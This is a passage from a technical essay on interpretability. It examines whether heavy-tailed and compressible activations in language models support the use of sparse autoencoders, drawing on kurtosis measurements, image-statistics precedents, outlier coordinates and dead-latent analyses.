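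A vector can also be compressible even if none of its coefficients is heavy-tailed. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* discusses maps of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. In the standard theory, each coefficient of such a map is Gaussian, but the variances differ greatly. When the authors sorted the coefficients from nine years of satellite data by size, they fell off quickly, so the map was compressible. For a simpler case, suppose 1 per cent of the coefficients have a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The largest 1 per cent then account for about 99 per cent of the squared length.

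This second kind of compressibility would not justify an SAE, because the same coefficients are large in every vector. Such a code is compact in Field's sense rather than sparse, and PCA would find it. If a different few coefficients dominate each vector, individual coefficients become heavy-tailed across tokens, so kurtosis has some value as a check once compressibility is established.

### A penalty need not be a prior

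L1 minimisation corresponds to a Laplace prior, yet it works even though vectors drawn from a Laplace distribution are poorly suited to sparse methods. Gribonval and colleagues attribute its success to the penalty's sharp corner at zero and, separately, to the fact that the vectors people apply it to happen to be compressible. The Laplace prior gives the penalty its corner, but vectors drawn from that prior are not compressible.

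Gribonval argued more generally in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (2011) that treating the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior is only one way to interpret penalised least squares. With Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior is also the solution of some penalised least squares problem, and the prior inferred from that problem's penalty is generally not the true one.

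Suppose, for example, that a coefficient is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and that we observe it as a readout u with Gaussian noise of variance s². The coefficient's posterior mean given u is tanh(u/s²). This value also solves a penalised least squares problem with a smooth penalty. Anyone who treated that penalty as a prior would wrongly conclude that the coefficient could take any value between −1 and +1.

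Gribonval and Machart's *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* later extended this result to noisy mixtures of several coefficients, which is the sparse coding setting, according to a NeurIPS review of the paper. Gribonval and Nikolova's *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) showed that penalised least squares can also give the posterior mean when the noise is not Gaussian. So neither the squared-error term nor the penalty in an SAE's loss commits the user to a belief about the data.

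This does not give the L1 penalty a better Bayesian justification. With Gaussian noise and a single direction, the slope of the posterior mean as a function of the readout equals the posterior variance divided by the noise variance s², so it is positive unless the coefficient is certain in advance. The L1 estimate stays at zero over a whole range of readouts, so it cannot be the posterior mean under any non-trivial prior. The posterior mean therefore always has a lower average squared error, and choosing L1 trades some accuracy for zeros and fast computation.

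Researchers who want a Bayesian method that gives sparse results tend to choose a prior other than the Laplace. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) estimates a model's coefficients under a Laplace prior and finds posterior distributions that are centred on the true values but so wide that draws from them are not sparse. It argues that a prior must either shrink each coefficient fully towards zero or push it away from zero to produce sparse draws. One alternative it describes is the spike-and-slab prior, which resembles the prior behind JumpReLU.

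Outside the Bayesian framework, L1 is a practical way to find a code with few non-zero coefficients. In *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) justify looking for such a code when the true model is already known to be sparse. They also justify it when the underlying problem is not sparse, because a sparse approximation is easier to interpret or requires less computation.

 

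Laplace vectors are incompressible, which counts against one justification for SAEs but not against the L1 penalty itself. A researcher can still use the penalty for either of the reasons Bach and colleagues give, ease of interpretation or prior knowledge of sparsity. But ease of interpretation does not show that the latents are the network's own features, and a Laplace fit cannot provide the prior knowledge of sparsity.

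### Power-law tails as graded sparsity

Defenders of the argument from heavy tails can also replace the Laplace distribution with one that has power-law tails. Suppose the probability of a coefficient exceeding t falls off as t^−α, where α is the tail index. The variance is infinite when α is below 2, so the second moment rule applies. In a vector of N such coefficients, the i-th largest is typically about (N/i)^(1/α), so its square is proportional to i^(−2/α). When α is below 2, the sum of i^(−2/α) stays bounded as N grows, so a fixed number of coefficients keeps a substantial share of the squared length.

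Sparsity then depends on the tail index α. As α approaches 0, a single coefficient holds almost all of the vector's length, which is sparsity in the ordinary sense. As α rises towards 2, the length spreads over more coefficients. The table gives rough values for keeping the largest 65 of 25,000 coefficients whose sizes follow a pure power law. Individual vectors vary a good deal around these values.

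| Distribution of sizes | Left out after keeping 65 of 25,000 |
|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1 | under 1% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | about 15% |
| Power law, α = 1.9 | about 45% |
| Power law, α = 3 | about 88% |
| Laplace | 94% |

This is an appealing way to describe sparsity because it doesn't require exact zeros, which are rare in noisy numerical systems. But the theorem's boundary at α = 2 matters less in practice. With α = 1.9, the variance is infinite, yet nearly half of the squared length is still missing at this size. A useful sparse code would need α well below 2.

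It is also a much stronger claim than that activations have a kurtosis above 3. Because such tails survive mixing, they should be visible in ordinary neurons too. The evidence for such tails in activations is mixed. The curve detector has exponential tails, which have finite moments of every order, and Kaul and colleagues found that some extreme values disappear when the architecture and the optimiser change.

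### Measuring compressibility directly

Plotting the share of squared length left out against the fraction of largest coefficients kept, separately for each token, would settle the question. With a complete dictionary, such as the one ICA produces, every activation vector has exactly one set of coefficients, so sorting them by magnitude is enough to draw the curve. If keeping the largest tenth of coefficients typically leaves out about 56 per cent of the squared length, the vectors are no more compressible than Gaussian ones, whatever the coefficients' kurtosis across tokens. Leaving out about 40 per cent would match independent Laplace draws, and leaving out a few per cent would support sparse coding, as long as the largest coefficients differ from token to token.

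Under superposition, this measurement would understate how sparse the features are, because each ICA coefficient mixes several of them. An overcomplete dictionary avoids this mixing but brings back the earlier problem that many codes fit the same vector, and an SAE is designed to produce a sparse one. A fairer test would build two sets of artificial activations from the SAE's own dictionary, one with independent Laplace coefficients and one with mostly zero coefficients, and train a new SAE on each. Reconstruction error on the real activations should then fall with the number of active latents in the same way as it does on one of the two sets.

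## What distributions real activations have

Most measurements of the shape of activations come from histograms that pool all the coordinates of many vectors. These histograms reflect differences in scale between coordinates more than they reflect features. A smaller, newer set of measurements follows one neuron or direction across tokens, which is the kind of evidence required for the argument from heavy tails.

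### The surveys of GPT-2 and Pythia

Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) plotted residual-stream values from GPT-2 Medium, pooling all the coordinates and tokens of a sequence into one histogram. The histogram looked nearly Gaussian to the researchers both near the input and at layer 10, apart from a few extreme outliers. In a slice of 64 coordinates from GPT-2 Small, two coordinates, one positive and one negative, were outliers for every token in successive blocks. Setting the outliers to zero makes the network's predictions much worse.

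Commenters on Conjecture's post disputed the word "Gaussian". One reported that exponential decay fitted some of the published curves well and a Gaussian did not. Another had found, in unpublished work, that the tails fell between those of a Gaussian and an exponential, typically closer to the exponential. This commenter also found that distributions differed greatly between directions, and that some were lopsided or two-peaked along directions chosen for sparsity. They guessed that random directions would be more Gaussian. A third suggested that each natural class of inputs produces its own Gaussian and that the histogram is the sum of many of them.

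Conjecture's sequel, *Basic facts about language models during training*, accepted the correction and placed GPT-2's activations between the Gaussian and logistic distributions. It also followed the Pythia models, with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, through 142 training checkpoints. The pooled residual-stream values started roughly Gaussian and became strongly logistic within the first few thousand of about 140,000 steps. So training produces the heavier tails, but this could be because the network learns features or because it gives different coordinates different scales.

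The outliers were too extreme to belong to the same heavy-tailed distribution as the other values. Conjecture suspected that they either were a numerical accident or had developed during training because they served a function.

### What the fitted shapes imply

The 2024 forum post that reported the logistic fits mentioned earlier compared distributions more systematically. Its author used sentences written by a language model, 200 for each combination of ten subjects and twelve styles. For each combination and each layer of three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, the author pooled the residual-stream values and found the best-fitting distribution from a range of candidates.

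For Pythia, the logistic distribution or one of two close relatives, the generalised logistic and the hyperbolic secant, fitted best in 85 per cent of cases. A Student's t distribution with 2 to 3.7 degrees of freedom fitted best in another 7.4 per cent. For GPT-2, a t distribution with few degrees of freedom fitted best in 37 per cent of cases. These models are small and old, but none of the newer measurements below includes a comparison of fitted distributions.

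The distributions differ a good deal in how much of its squared length a vector loses when only the largest tenth of its entries are kept. The last column of the table shows this loss for each distribution, assuming the entries are independent draws from it.

| Distribution | Kurtosis | Left out after keeping the largest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 56% |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 49% |
| Hyperbolic secant | 5 | 45% |
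| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | infinite | 29% |

All moments of the logistic and hyperbolic secant distributions are finite, and vectors drawn from either are even less compressible than Laplace vectors. A t distribution has a finite variance only above 2 degrees of freedom and a finite fourth moment only above 4. The range found for Pythia lies between these two thresholds, where neither of the moment rules of Gribonval and colleagues predicts whether sparse methods will work. Kurtosis is also a poor summary in this range because the sample value, though always finite, tends to keep growing as one collects more data.

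These figures describe the coordinates, each of which mixes many features, and not the features themselves.

Many of the histograms also had small extra peaks on either side of the main one. In a sequel, the author tried to predict a sentence's subject and style from the pooled values alone, ignoring which coordinate each value came from. Using only values from the outlying peaks worked slightly better than using all of them in four of the six models, but failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models. The tails therefore depend on the text in at least the other four. But a coordinate that is large for every input can still vary a little with the language or style, so this does not show that the tail values come from features that are usually absent.

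### How pooling coordinates creates tails

Suppose every coordinate is exactly Gaussian across tokens, with mean zero, and coordinate i has variance σᵢ². Its fourth moment is 3σᵢ⁴. Averaging over the coordinates gives

pooled kurtosis = 3 × mean(σᵢ⁴) / (mean(σᵢ²))²

The result is 3 if all the variances are equal and larger if they differ, as in the earlier example with two standard deviations. With a suitable spread of variances, a pool of Gaussian coordinates can have exactly a logistic, hyperbolic secant, Laplace or Student's t distribution. The 2024 fits could therefore come from a network where no individual coordinate has heavy tails.

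The coordinates of real activations can differ greatly in scale. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models whose middle layers have very large activations, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. A few coordinates can then dominate the pooled kurtosis.

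Differences in the coordinates' averages can add separate peaks. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) averaged each of the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B over the last tokens of 1,000 texts. The averages mostly grew with depth and tended to keep the same sign from layer to layer. In a model with 768 coordinates, one coordinate with an unusually large average contributes about 0.13 per cent of the pooled values, all close together. This could explain some of the small peaks in the GPT-2 histograms. An easy test would be to subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation before pooling. If the heavy tails remained, differences between coordinates could not be their only cause.

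### Larger and newer models

Many of the newer measurements come from research on making models more efficient to run. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted pooled activations at three depths in Llama-3-8B. The vectors entering the attention and MLP blocks looked roughly Gaussian, while the intermediate values inside both kinds of block looked more like a Laplace distribution. (An MLP block processes each token's vector separately through a layer of neurons.) They judged the shapes by comparing the plots with fitted curves by eye and did not report a kurtosis.

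*Prox* (2026) reports the same contrast in Qwen3-8B, where the input to the MLP block is roughly Gaussian and the neuron activations are roughly Laplacian. *Expected Attention* (2025) also describes the vectors entering MLP blocks as approximately Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. Activations within the same layer can therefore have quite different distributions, depending on whether they come from the residual stream or the neurons.

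*Prox* explains the Laplacian shape as many negligible values plus a small fraction that carries most of the squared length. In a Laplace sample, however, roughly the largest third of the values carries 90 per cent of the squared length.

Liu and colleagues also set the smallest activations to zero throughout the network and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.67 with half of the activations removed and to 9.06 with 65 per cent removed. Removing the smallest half is a weak test of sparsity, because even a Gaussian vector would lose only 7 per cent of its squared length. Perplexity rises rapidly beyond that point, which suggests that activations are far from sparse in the network's own coordinates. This is expected under superposition, so it is not evidence against sparse features in other directions.

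A distribution's shape, as judged from a histogram, can also be badly inconsistent with its kurtosis. In *DartQuant*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 activations from each of five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and described their distribution as close to Laplacian. A Laplace distribution has an excess kurtosis of 3, but their table lists values from 37 to 245.

The two descriptions are compatible if the Laplace curve fits everything except a few outliers. Replacing one value in 10,000 in a Laplace sample with a value 43 times the sample's standard deviation raises the excess kurtosis to about 245, but the histogram looks the same. Shao and colleagues found that activations were close to Gaussian after a rotation, with relatively few outliers. We would expect this if a few coordinates caused the tails, but a rotation would also hide sparse features by mixing them.

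### Neurons that are exactly zero

Some networks allow a more direct check because their neurons can be exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the share of zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, whose MLP blocks use a squared ReLU, which returns zero for any negative input. On average, 92.7 per cent of the neuron activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.8 per cent in each of the 256 batches of text. In a much smaller transformer with the same activation function, the share rose from about 50 per cent at the start of training to 82 per cent. A ReLU returns zero about half the time when positive and negative inputs are equally common, so the increase must come from training.

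This sparsity is real, and it also makes the neurons heavy-tailed. A neuron that is zero 92.7 per cent of the time has a kurtosis of about 12 even if it always takes the same value when active. But neurons can mix features, so 7 per cent of neurons being active does not imply that 7 per cent of features are.

The result also depends on the activation function. As *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out, most modern language models use smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU, which do not produce exact zeros. Many values are still small enough to ignore, but how many depends on the cut-off. Llama and Qwen are models of this kind, so their Laplacian histograms have no spike at exactly zero to separate inactive neurons from weakly active ones.

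### One neuron or direction at a time

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measures each neuron's activations on inputs from one concept at a time. Across all the neurons of a Llama model, these distributions were nearly symmetric, with an average kurtosis close to 3. In GPT-2, the kurtosis moved steadily closer to 3 with depth.

These results fit the third commenter's suggestion, since a neuron can be Gaussian within each concept and still have heavy tails overall. Suppose a neuron has a standard deviation of 1 on every concept, and an average of 5 on a concept that makes up 1 per cent of tokens and 0 on all others. Its overall kurtosis is about 6.7, slightly above the Laplace distribution's 6, and the heavy tail comes from a sparse feature. If the neuron instead has an average of 0 on every concept, but its standard deviation is three times as large on half of the tokens as on the other half,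 its kurtosis is about 4.9 without any rare concept. Both examples are Gaussian within each concept, so we can only tell them apart by comparing the concepts' averages and standard deviations.

The most relevant measurement comes from Liu and Han, who compared activations along random, SAE and ICA directions. The values along random directions were close to Gaussian, as one of Conjecture's commenters had guessed. Kurtosis was higher along the SAE and ICA directions. Pooling values from different directions cannot explain this, because each figure describes a single direction. Variation in the vectors' overall length cannot explain it either, because Liu and Han removed that variation.

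Liu and Han also list the excess kurtosis of 50 randomly chosen ICA components from each of their three models. The medians are about 24 for GPT-2, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen, and all but about a dozen of the 150 components have heavier tails than a Laplace distribution. A feature that is present 13 per cent of the time and Gaussian when present would have an excess kurtosis of 20, but many continuous distributions with no zeros would too. ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions, so these figures describe each layer's extreme directions, not its typical ones.

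Liu and Han classed 16 of the 19 components with an excess kurtosis above 100 as responding mainly to a particular word or symbol. For example, a GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298, compared with 31 for one that tracks video-game language and 23 for one that tracks repeated section headers. Directions for individual words are sparse, as expected, because each position in a text holds only one token. The broader features that interpretability researchers usually care about have lighter tails here, so kurtosis gives weaker evidence about them.

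### Why latent histograms are partly circular

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps to determine the shape of its latents' activation distributions, so these distributions are a less direct view of the underlying features than they seem. For example, if a latent's readout is Gaussian and the latent is active only when the readout is in its top 1 per cent, the latent is zero for the other 99 per cent of tokens. The latent's kurtosis is then about 450, and its active values follow a nearly exponential distribution, because the far tail of a Gaussian looks almost exponential over a short range. A latent that had found a genuine sparse feature with exponentially distributed strengths could produce the same histogram, so a rarely active latent with an exponential tail is poor evidence about the underlying activations.

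The type of SAE also affects the histogram. A JumpReLU leaves a gap between zero and its threshold even if the readouts have no gap, so the encoder alone can make a histogram look two-peaked. Liu and Han likewise found it natural that SAE latents often peak at a single token, because training encourages sparsity.

Their own comparison avoids part of the problem by using unthresholded readouts along SAE directions. But SAE training may still favour heavy-tailed directions. A peak in the unthresholded readouts, well above the main group of values, would be stronger evidence because no choice of threshold could create it.

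### The measurement that is missing

The studies above report fitted shapes for pooled coordinates or kurtosis values for individual directions. None reports the full distribution along individual directions in a recent model for ordinary neurons, residual-stream coordinates, and random, ICA and SAE directions. Such a measurement should use readouts before any threshold, on tokens not used to choose the directions, and show results with and without length normalisation.

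Such histograms could distinguish distributions that kurtosis cannot. If a direction carries a feature that is usually absent and fairly strong when present, most readouts should form a narrow group around a baseline, with a second group further out. Inspecting the tokens in the second group would show whether they share a recognisable property. A smooth distribution with a single peak would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a feature that varies continuously or from a sparse one blurred by interference. Recording all the directions on the same tokens would show whether their large values occur on different tokens, as expected if the features are sparse, or all on the same few.

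## Heavy tails that arise without sparse features

Accurate measurements of heavy tails don't establish that a network's features are sparse. Histograms pooled across coordinates have heavy tails whenever the coordinates differ enough in scale, and ordinary training produces such differences. Activations along a single direction have heavy tails whenever some tokens have much longer activation vectors than others. Neither mechanism involves sparse structure, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the data would still return a sparse code. If nearly every trained network has a kurtosis above 3 for reasons like these, finding a high kurtosis barely changes the odds that the network's features are sparse.

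These causes leave different traces in the data, however, so one can check for each of them.

### Vectors of varying length

Suppose that each activation vector is x = s·g, where g is a Gaussian vector and s is a positive random number drawn independently for each token. This is a Gaussian scale mixture, which *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) defines in simple terms as a mixture of Gaussians that differ only in scale. Along any direction a, the value is y = s(aᵀg), and aᵀg is Gaussian with some variance v. So E[y²] = vE[s²] and E[y⁴] = 3v²E[s⁴], which gives

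kurtosis of y = 3E[s⁴] / E[s²]²

The variance v cancels, so the kurtosis is the same in every direction. If s is 1 for 90 per cent of tokens and 5 for the other 10 per cent, then E[s²] is 3.4, E[s⁴] is 63.4, and the kurtosis is about 16.5. A feature that is present 18 per cent of the time and Gaussian when present would have the same kurtosis. But this data contains no such feature. Once the data is whitened, every set of perpendicular axes describes it equally well.

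We can tell sparse features from a scale mixture by projecting the data onto a random direction. If the data is a sum of many independent sparse features, the projection mixes them and looks nearly Gaussian. If the data is a scale mixture, the projection is exactly as heavy-tailed as it would be along any other direction.

### The precedent in image statistics

Vision scientists had this argument about photographs, where the case for heavy tails had its early success. Contrast varies across a photograph, so a patch of clear sky produces weak responses in nearly all filters and a patch of foliage produces strong ones. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, found that Gaussian scale mixtures accurately describe wavelet coefficients, including their heavy tails and the dependence between them. The standard deviation of one coefficient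 typically grows with the absolute values of its neighbours, which would not happen if the coefficients were independent sources. The coefficients became Gaussian when Wainwright and Simoncelli divided them by an estimate of the local scale.

Occlusion is a related explanation for heavy tails. In images, differences in brightness between nearby points roughly follow a Laplace distribution. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) attributes this shape to variation in which objects cover the points. Different arrangements of objects produce distributions of different widths, and the mixture of these distributions has heavy tails.

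*Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) lists several observations that do not fit the model behind ICA. One, which it credits to Baddeley, is that even filters with random weights that sum to zero have outputs with high kurtosis. If patches were sums of independent sparse parts, the output of a random filter should become more Gaussian as the patches grow.

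They tested this on patches from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels. After running ICA, they measured the kurtosis along a large number of random directions and compared it with the kurtosis in two artificial datasets:

- In the spherical data, each patch's vector kept its length but pointed in a random direction, so no direction was special.
- In the factorial data, they drew each ICA coefficient independently from its own observed distribution. This kept the coefficients' heavy tails but removed any tendency for them to be large together.

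In the factorial data, kurtosis ranged from about 5 to 16 for the smallest patches and approached 3 as the patches grew. The average kurtosis of the real patches stayed close to that of the spherical data at every size. Lyu and Simoncelli also rescaled the vectors so that their lengths followed the distribution expected of a Gaussian. For pairs of filter responses less than 16 pixels apart, this removed nearly all the statistical dependence, while ICA removed little more than PCA did. Pairs much further apart were already nearly independent, and rescaling could make them more dependent, so a common scale describes nearby responses well but not a whole photograph.

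*Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) compares how well ICA and spherical models predict held-out image patches. For colour patches of 7 by 7 pixels, the ICA model has over 10,000 adjustable parameters after whitening, while the spherical model, which describes only the length of the whitened vector, has two. The table shows how many bits per component each model saves compared with one that uses random whitened axes.

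| Model | Colour images | Grey images |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Spherical, two parameters | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Eichhorn and colleagues also shuffled the values of each ICA coefficient separately among the patches, then rotated the result to random axes. The values along those axes became very close to Gaussian, whereas in the real data they had a Laplacian shape. So the heavy tails along random axes came from coefficients being large in the same patches.

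These results weaken the precedent from vision but don't overturn it. ICA would return arbitrary axes on perfectly spherical data, but it reliably returns edges on photographs. Kurtosis also varied more between directions in Lyu and Simoncelli's real patches than in their spherical data. The curves that Eichhorn and colleagues fitted to colour patches imply a kurtosis of about 5.7 along random directions and 9.2 along ICA directions. The heavy tails therefore depend partly on direction, although a large part of them does not.

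*The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) suggests that a single scale factor can't fully describe how variation changes across an image. The relative sizes of the variation in different directions also change, and at any one place most of the variation lies close to a low-dimensional subspace. Scrambling the images' phases removes the effect. This structure is closer to what sparse coding assumes, since only a few directions matter at a given place and they differ from place to place.

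### Length in language models

The objection from photographs applies to language models only to the extent that the vectors' lengths vary. In a 2026 forum post, Guda reports that residual-stream vectors had nearly the same length within each model tested. This is evidence against varying length as an explanation for the heavy tails, but the vectors came from three sets of 84 to 224 prompts that Guda designed, and lengths might vary more in ordinary text.

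Liu and Han found that random directions were nearly Gaussian while ICA directions were heavy-tailed. This gap is stronger evidence of sparse features, because a common scale factor would have raised the kurtosis of all directions alike, as it largely does in photographs. They had normalised the vectors' lengths, so their results don't show how heavy-tailed random directions are in the raw activations. But most transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so the raw lengths have less effect on the network's computation.

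### Outlier coordinates and the optimiser

The sceptic's case is stronger when kurtosis is measured across the coordinates of a single token's vector. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is puzzling because a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction should spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

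In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at some point in a test batch of 128 sequences. To avoid relying on a cut-off, they also computed the kurtosis across each token's coordinates and averaged it over tokens.

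If features point in random directions, this kurtosis should be 3. Drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result gives a random direction. A sum of such directions, weighted by feature strength, also has Gaussian coordinates, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

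They then tested possible causes one at a time. Standard layer normalisation treats the axes slightly differently, so they replaced it with a version that gives the same result in any rotated coordinate system. The model performed just as well, and the tails were, if anything, heavier. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic favours keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, they rotated the trained model's weights and found that its loss barely changed.

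The remaining possibility was that rotation matters during training. Elhage and colleagues trained two more models in which fixed random rotations separated the residual stream from the layers that read from and write to it. One used the same rotation throughout, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis across their residual-stream coordinates was almost exactly 3. But in the first model, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used. In the second, where no two layers shared a coordinate system, only small tails appeared. The layers therefore seem to create the outliers together, and the model does not need them in the residual stream.

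This left Adam, the standard optimiser, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history, which makes the coordinate axes special. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) provides a more direct test because it treats all directions alike. When a model with 12 million parameters was trained to write children's stories using Adam, its excess kurtosis rose above 100. When the same model was trained using SGD with momentum, its excess kurtosis stayed near 0, although it took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

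Heavy tails also depend on the architecture. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, the modified model predicted text as well as the standard one, while its kurtosis was up to 10,000 times lower in places. They also found that outliers depend on large step sizes in optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight.

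The paper's kurtosis measure calculates the typical size of each coordinate over all tokens and then compares coordinates, so it detects coordinates that are large on average. A formula in the paper implies that, if all vectors have the same length, the average squared cosine similarity between tokens' vectors is at least the kurtosis divided by d. Random directions would give about 1/d, so with a kurtosis of 100, the average squared similarity is at least 100 times as high as for random directions. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from sparse features, which should distinguish tokens from each other.

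None of this is evidence that features are dense, because the argument for a kurtosis of 3 in rotated coordinates holds whether a token has one active feature or thousands. Elhage and colleagues add that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove the axes are ordinary, because features aligned with the axes would also produce it if their strengths were Gaussian.

### Outliers on particular tokens

Some outliers appear only on certain tokens, and researchers often call the extreme cases massive activations. These outliers affect kurtosis across tokens, unlike a coordinate that is always large. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 except on one token in a thousand, where its value is 100, its kurtosis across tokens is about 830. In a 768-dimensional space where the other coordinates are ordinary Gaussians, a typical random direction would have a kurtosis of only about 3.2, but a search for heavy-tailed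 directions would readily find the outlier coordinate.

Whether this should count as a sparse feature is debatable. The value is large on few tokens, and it may even mark something recognisable, such as the start of a text. But one rare signal is not evidence that thousands of other features are also rare. Evidence for sparse coding in general has to come from many directions whose activations are large on different tokens.

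### Tails from depth alone

A network can also have heavy tails before training. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates a theorem from *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) about fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights. The theorem says that the probability of a unit in layer ℓ exceeding t is at most exp(−t^(2/ℓ)), up to constants. This bound is Gaussian in the first layer and exponential in the second. From the third layer on, it allows tails that are heavy in the strict statistical sense.

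Varying length is again the mechanism. Given the output of the previous layer, a unit's value is Gaussian with a variance proportional to that output's squared length. The length is itself random, so each additional layer adds another random scale factor. For a network with ReLU units, n of them per layer, and no biases, one can calculate the kurtosis of a unit's value before the ReLU:

kurtosis in layer ℓ = 3(1 + 5/n)^(ℓ−1)

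In layer 12, the kurtosis is about 260 if each layer has 10 units but only 3.2 if each has 768. In wide networks, the heavier tails are so far out that they hardly affect the kurtosis.

The theorem is also about a different kind of variation. It describes one unit's value on a fixed input as the weights vary from one random network to another, whereas interpretability researchers study one network as the tokens vary. Conjecture's measurements of Pythia suggest that depth was not the main cause there, since the heavy tails appeared during training. (What SAEs find in random transformers is a separate problem.)

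### Why outliers leave latents dead

Coordinates that are always large can make an SAE fail even when the activations do contain sparse features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to explain why the same SAE design left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They measure the severity of outliers by

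γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation vector and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate across tokens. A high γ means that the vectors are mostly a constant offset, with comparatively little variation between tokens.

Before training, each latent has a random encoder direction w. Its readout is the sum of a constant part, w·μ, and a part that varies with the token, w·(x − μ). If the constant part is sufficiently negative, no token can push the readout above zero, so the latent is dead from the start. Across latents, the constant part varies about γ times as much as the varying part does across tokens. In 100,000 tokens, a Gaussian varying part reaches a maximum of about 4.26 standard deviations. The share of latents that are dead at the start is therefore

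Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to rank among the k largest on at least one token. Simon and colleagues derive a similar formula for this case, which is accurate when γ is above about 3. The table applies both formulas to an SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64.

| γ | Readout never positive | Never among the top 64 |
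|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

They checked the prediction on 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start of training was 0.82 for latents whose readouts are never positive and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top k. Training revives many latents, but those whose readouts are never positive revive only after the SAE's bias has learned the offset. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after two million steps.

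A constant offset has no effect on kurtosis across tokens, so this finding doesn't mean that heavy-tailed directions are bad for SAEs. Simon and colleagues found that heavy tails lead to fewer dead latents than predicted, because an occasional very large value can activate a latent that would have stayed dead under a Gaussian.

The remedy is to centre the SAE's inputs by subtracting their average vector, or equivalently to start the SAE's bias at that average. This alone reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83 per cent to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and centred inputs also captured more of the 187 known biological concepts (100) than an SAE with 8,192 latents and uncentred inputs (73). An SAE's poor performance is therefore weak evidence against sparse features unless its inputs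 were centred.

Centring still left 73 per cent of latents dead at the start in Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 per cent of the variance. Whitening the activations eliminated the dead latents.

### A test that removes length and outliers

Since researchers can remove varying length and outlier coordinates from the data, a defender of the argument from heavy tails can ask what is left afterwards. Lyu and Simoncelli's comparison with spherical data provides a template. Adapted to a language model, it could run as follows:

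1. Collect activation vectors from ordinary text and subtract the average vector.
2. Remove the few coordinates with extreme values.
3. Whiten the rest, dropping directions with almost no variance.
4. Divide each whitened vector by its length.
5. Create a surrogate dataset of vectors with the same length and random directions.
6. Search both datasets for the directions with the highest kurtosis, using half the tokens, and measure the kurtosis of those directions on the other half.

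Liu and Han normalised lengths before whitening, but if one huge coordinate dominates a vector, its total length can stay nearly constant while the other coordinates vary in scale. Normalising after whitening avoids this problem. It also slightly biases the test against finding sparse features, because a token on which a feature is very strong has a longer vector, and dividing by that length makes the feature look weaker. Removing coordinates could also discard real features, so the test is worth repeating with them included.

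In the surrogate, every direction has a true kurtosis of 3d/(d + 2), or about 2.99 for 768 dimensions. The search will find directions that look heavy-tailed by chance, but their kurtosis should return to about 2.99 on the other half of the tokens. If the same happens with the directions found in the real activations, there is no evidence of heavy tails beyond what length and outliers explain. Sparse features could still be present, but too evenly mixed for this test to detect.

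Even modest excess kurtosis along a feature's direction would be measurable, though finding that direction is harder. In the earlier example with 5,000 sparse features in 512 dimensions, the excess kurtosis was about 2.7, while the sampling error for a Gaussian direction is only about 0.015 with 100,000 held-out tokens.

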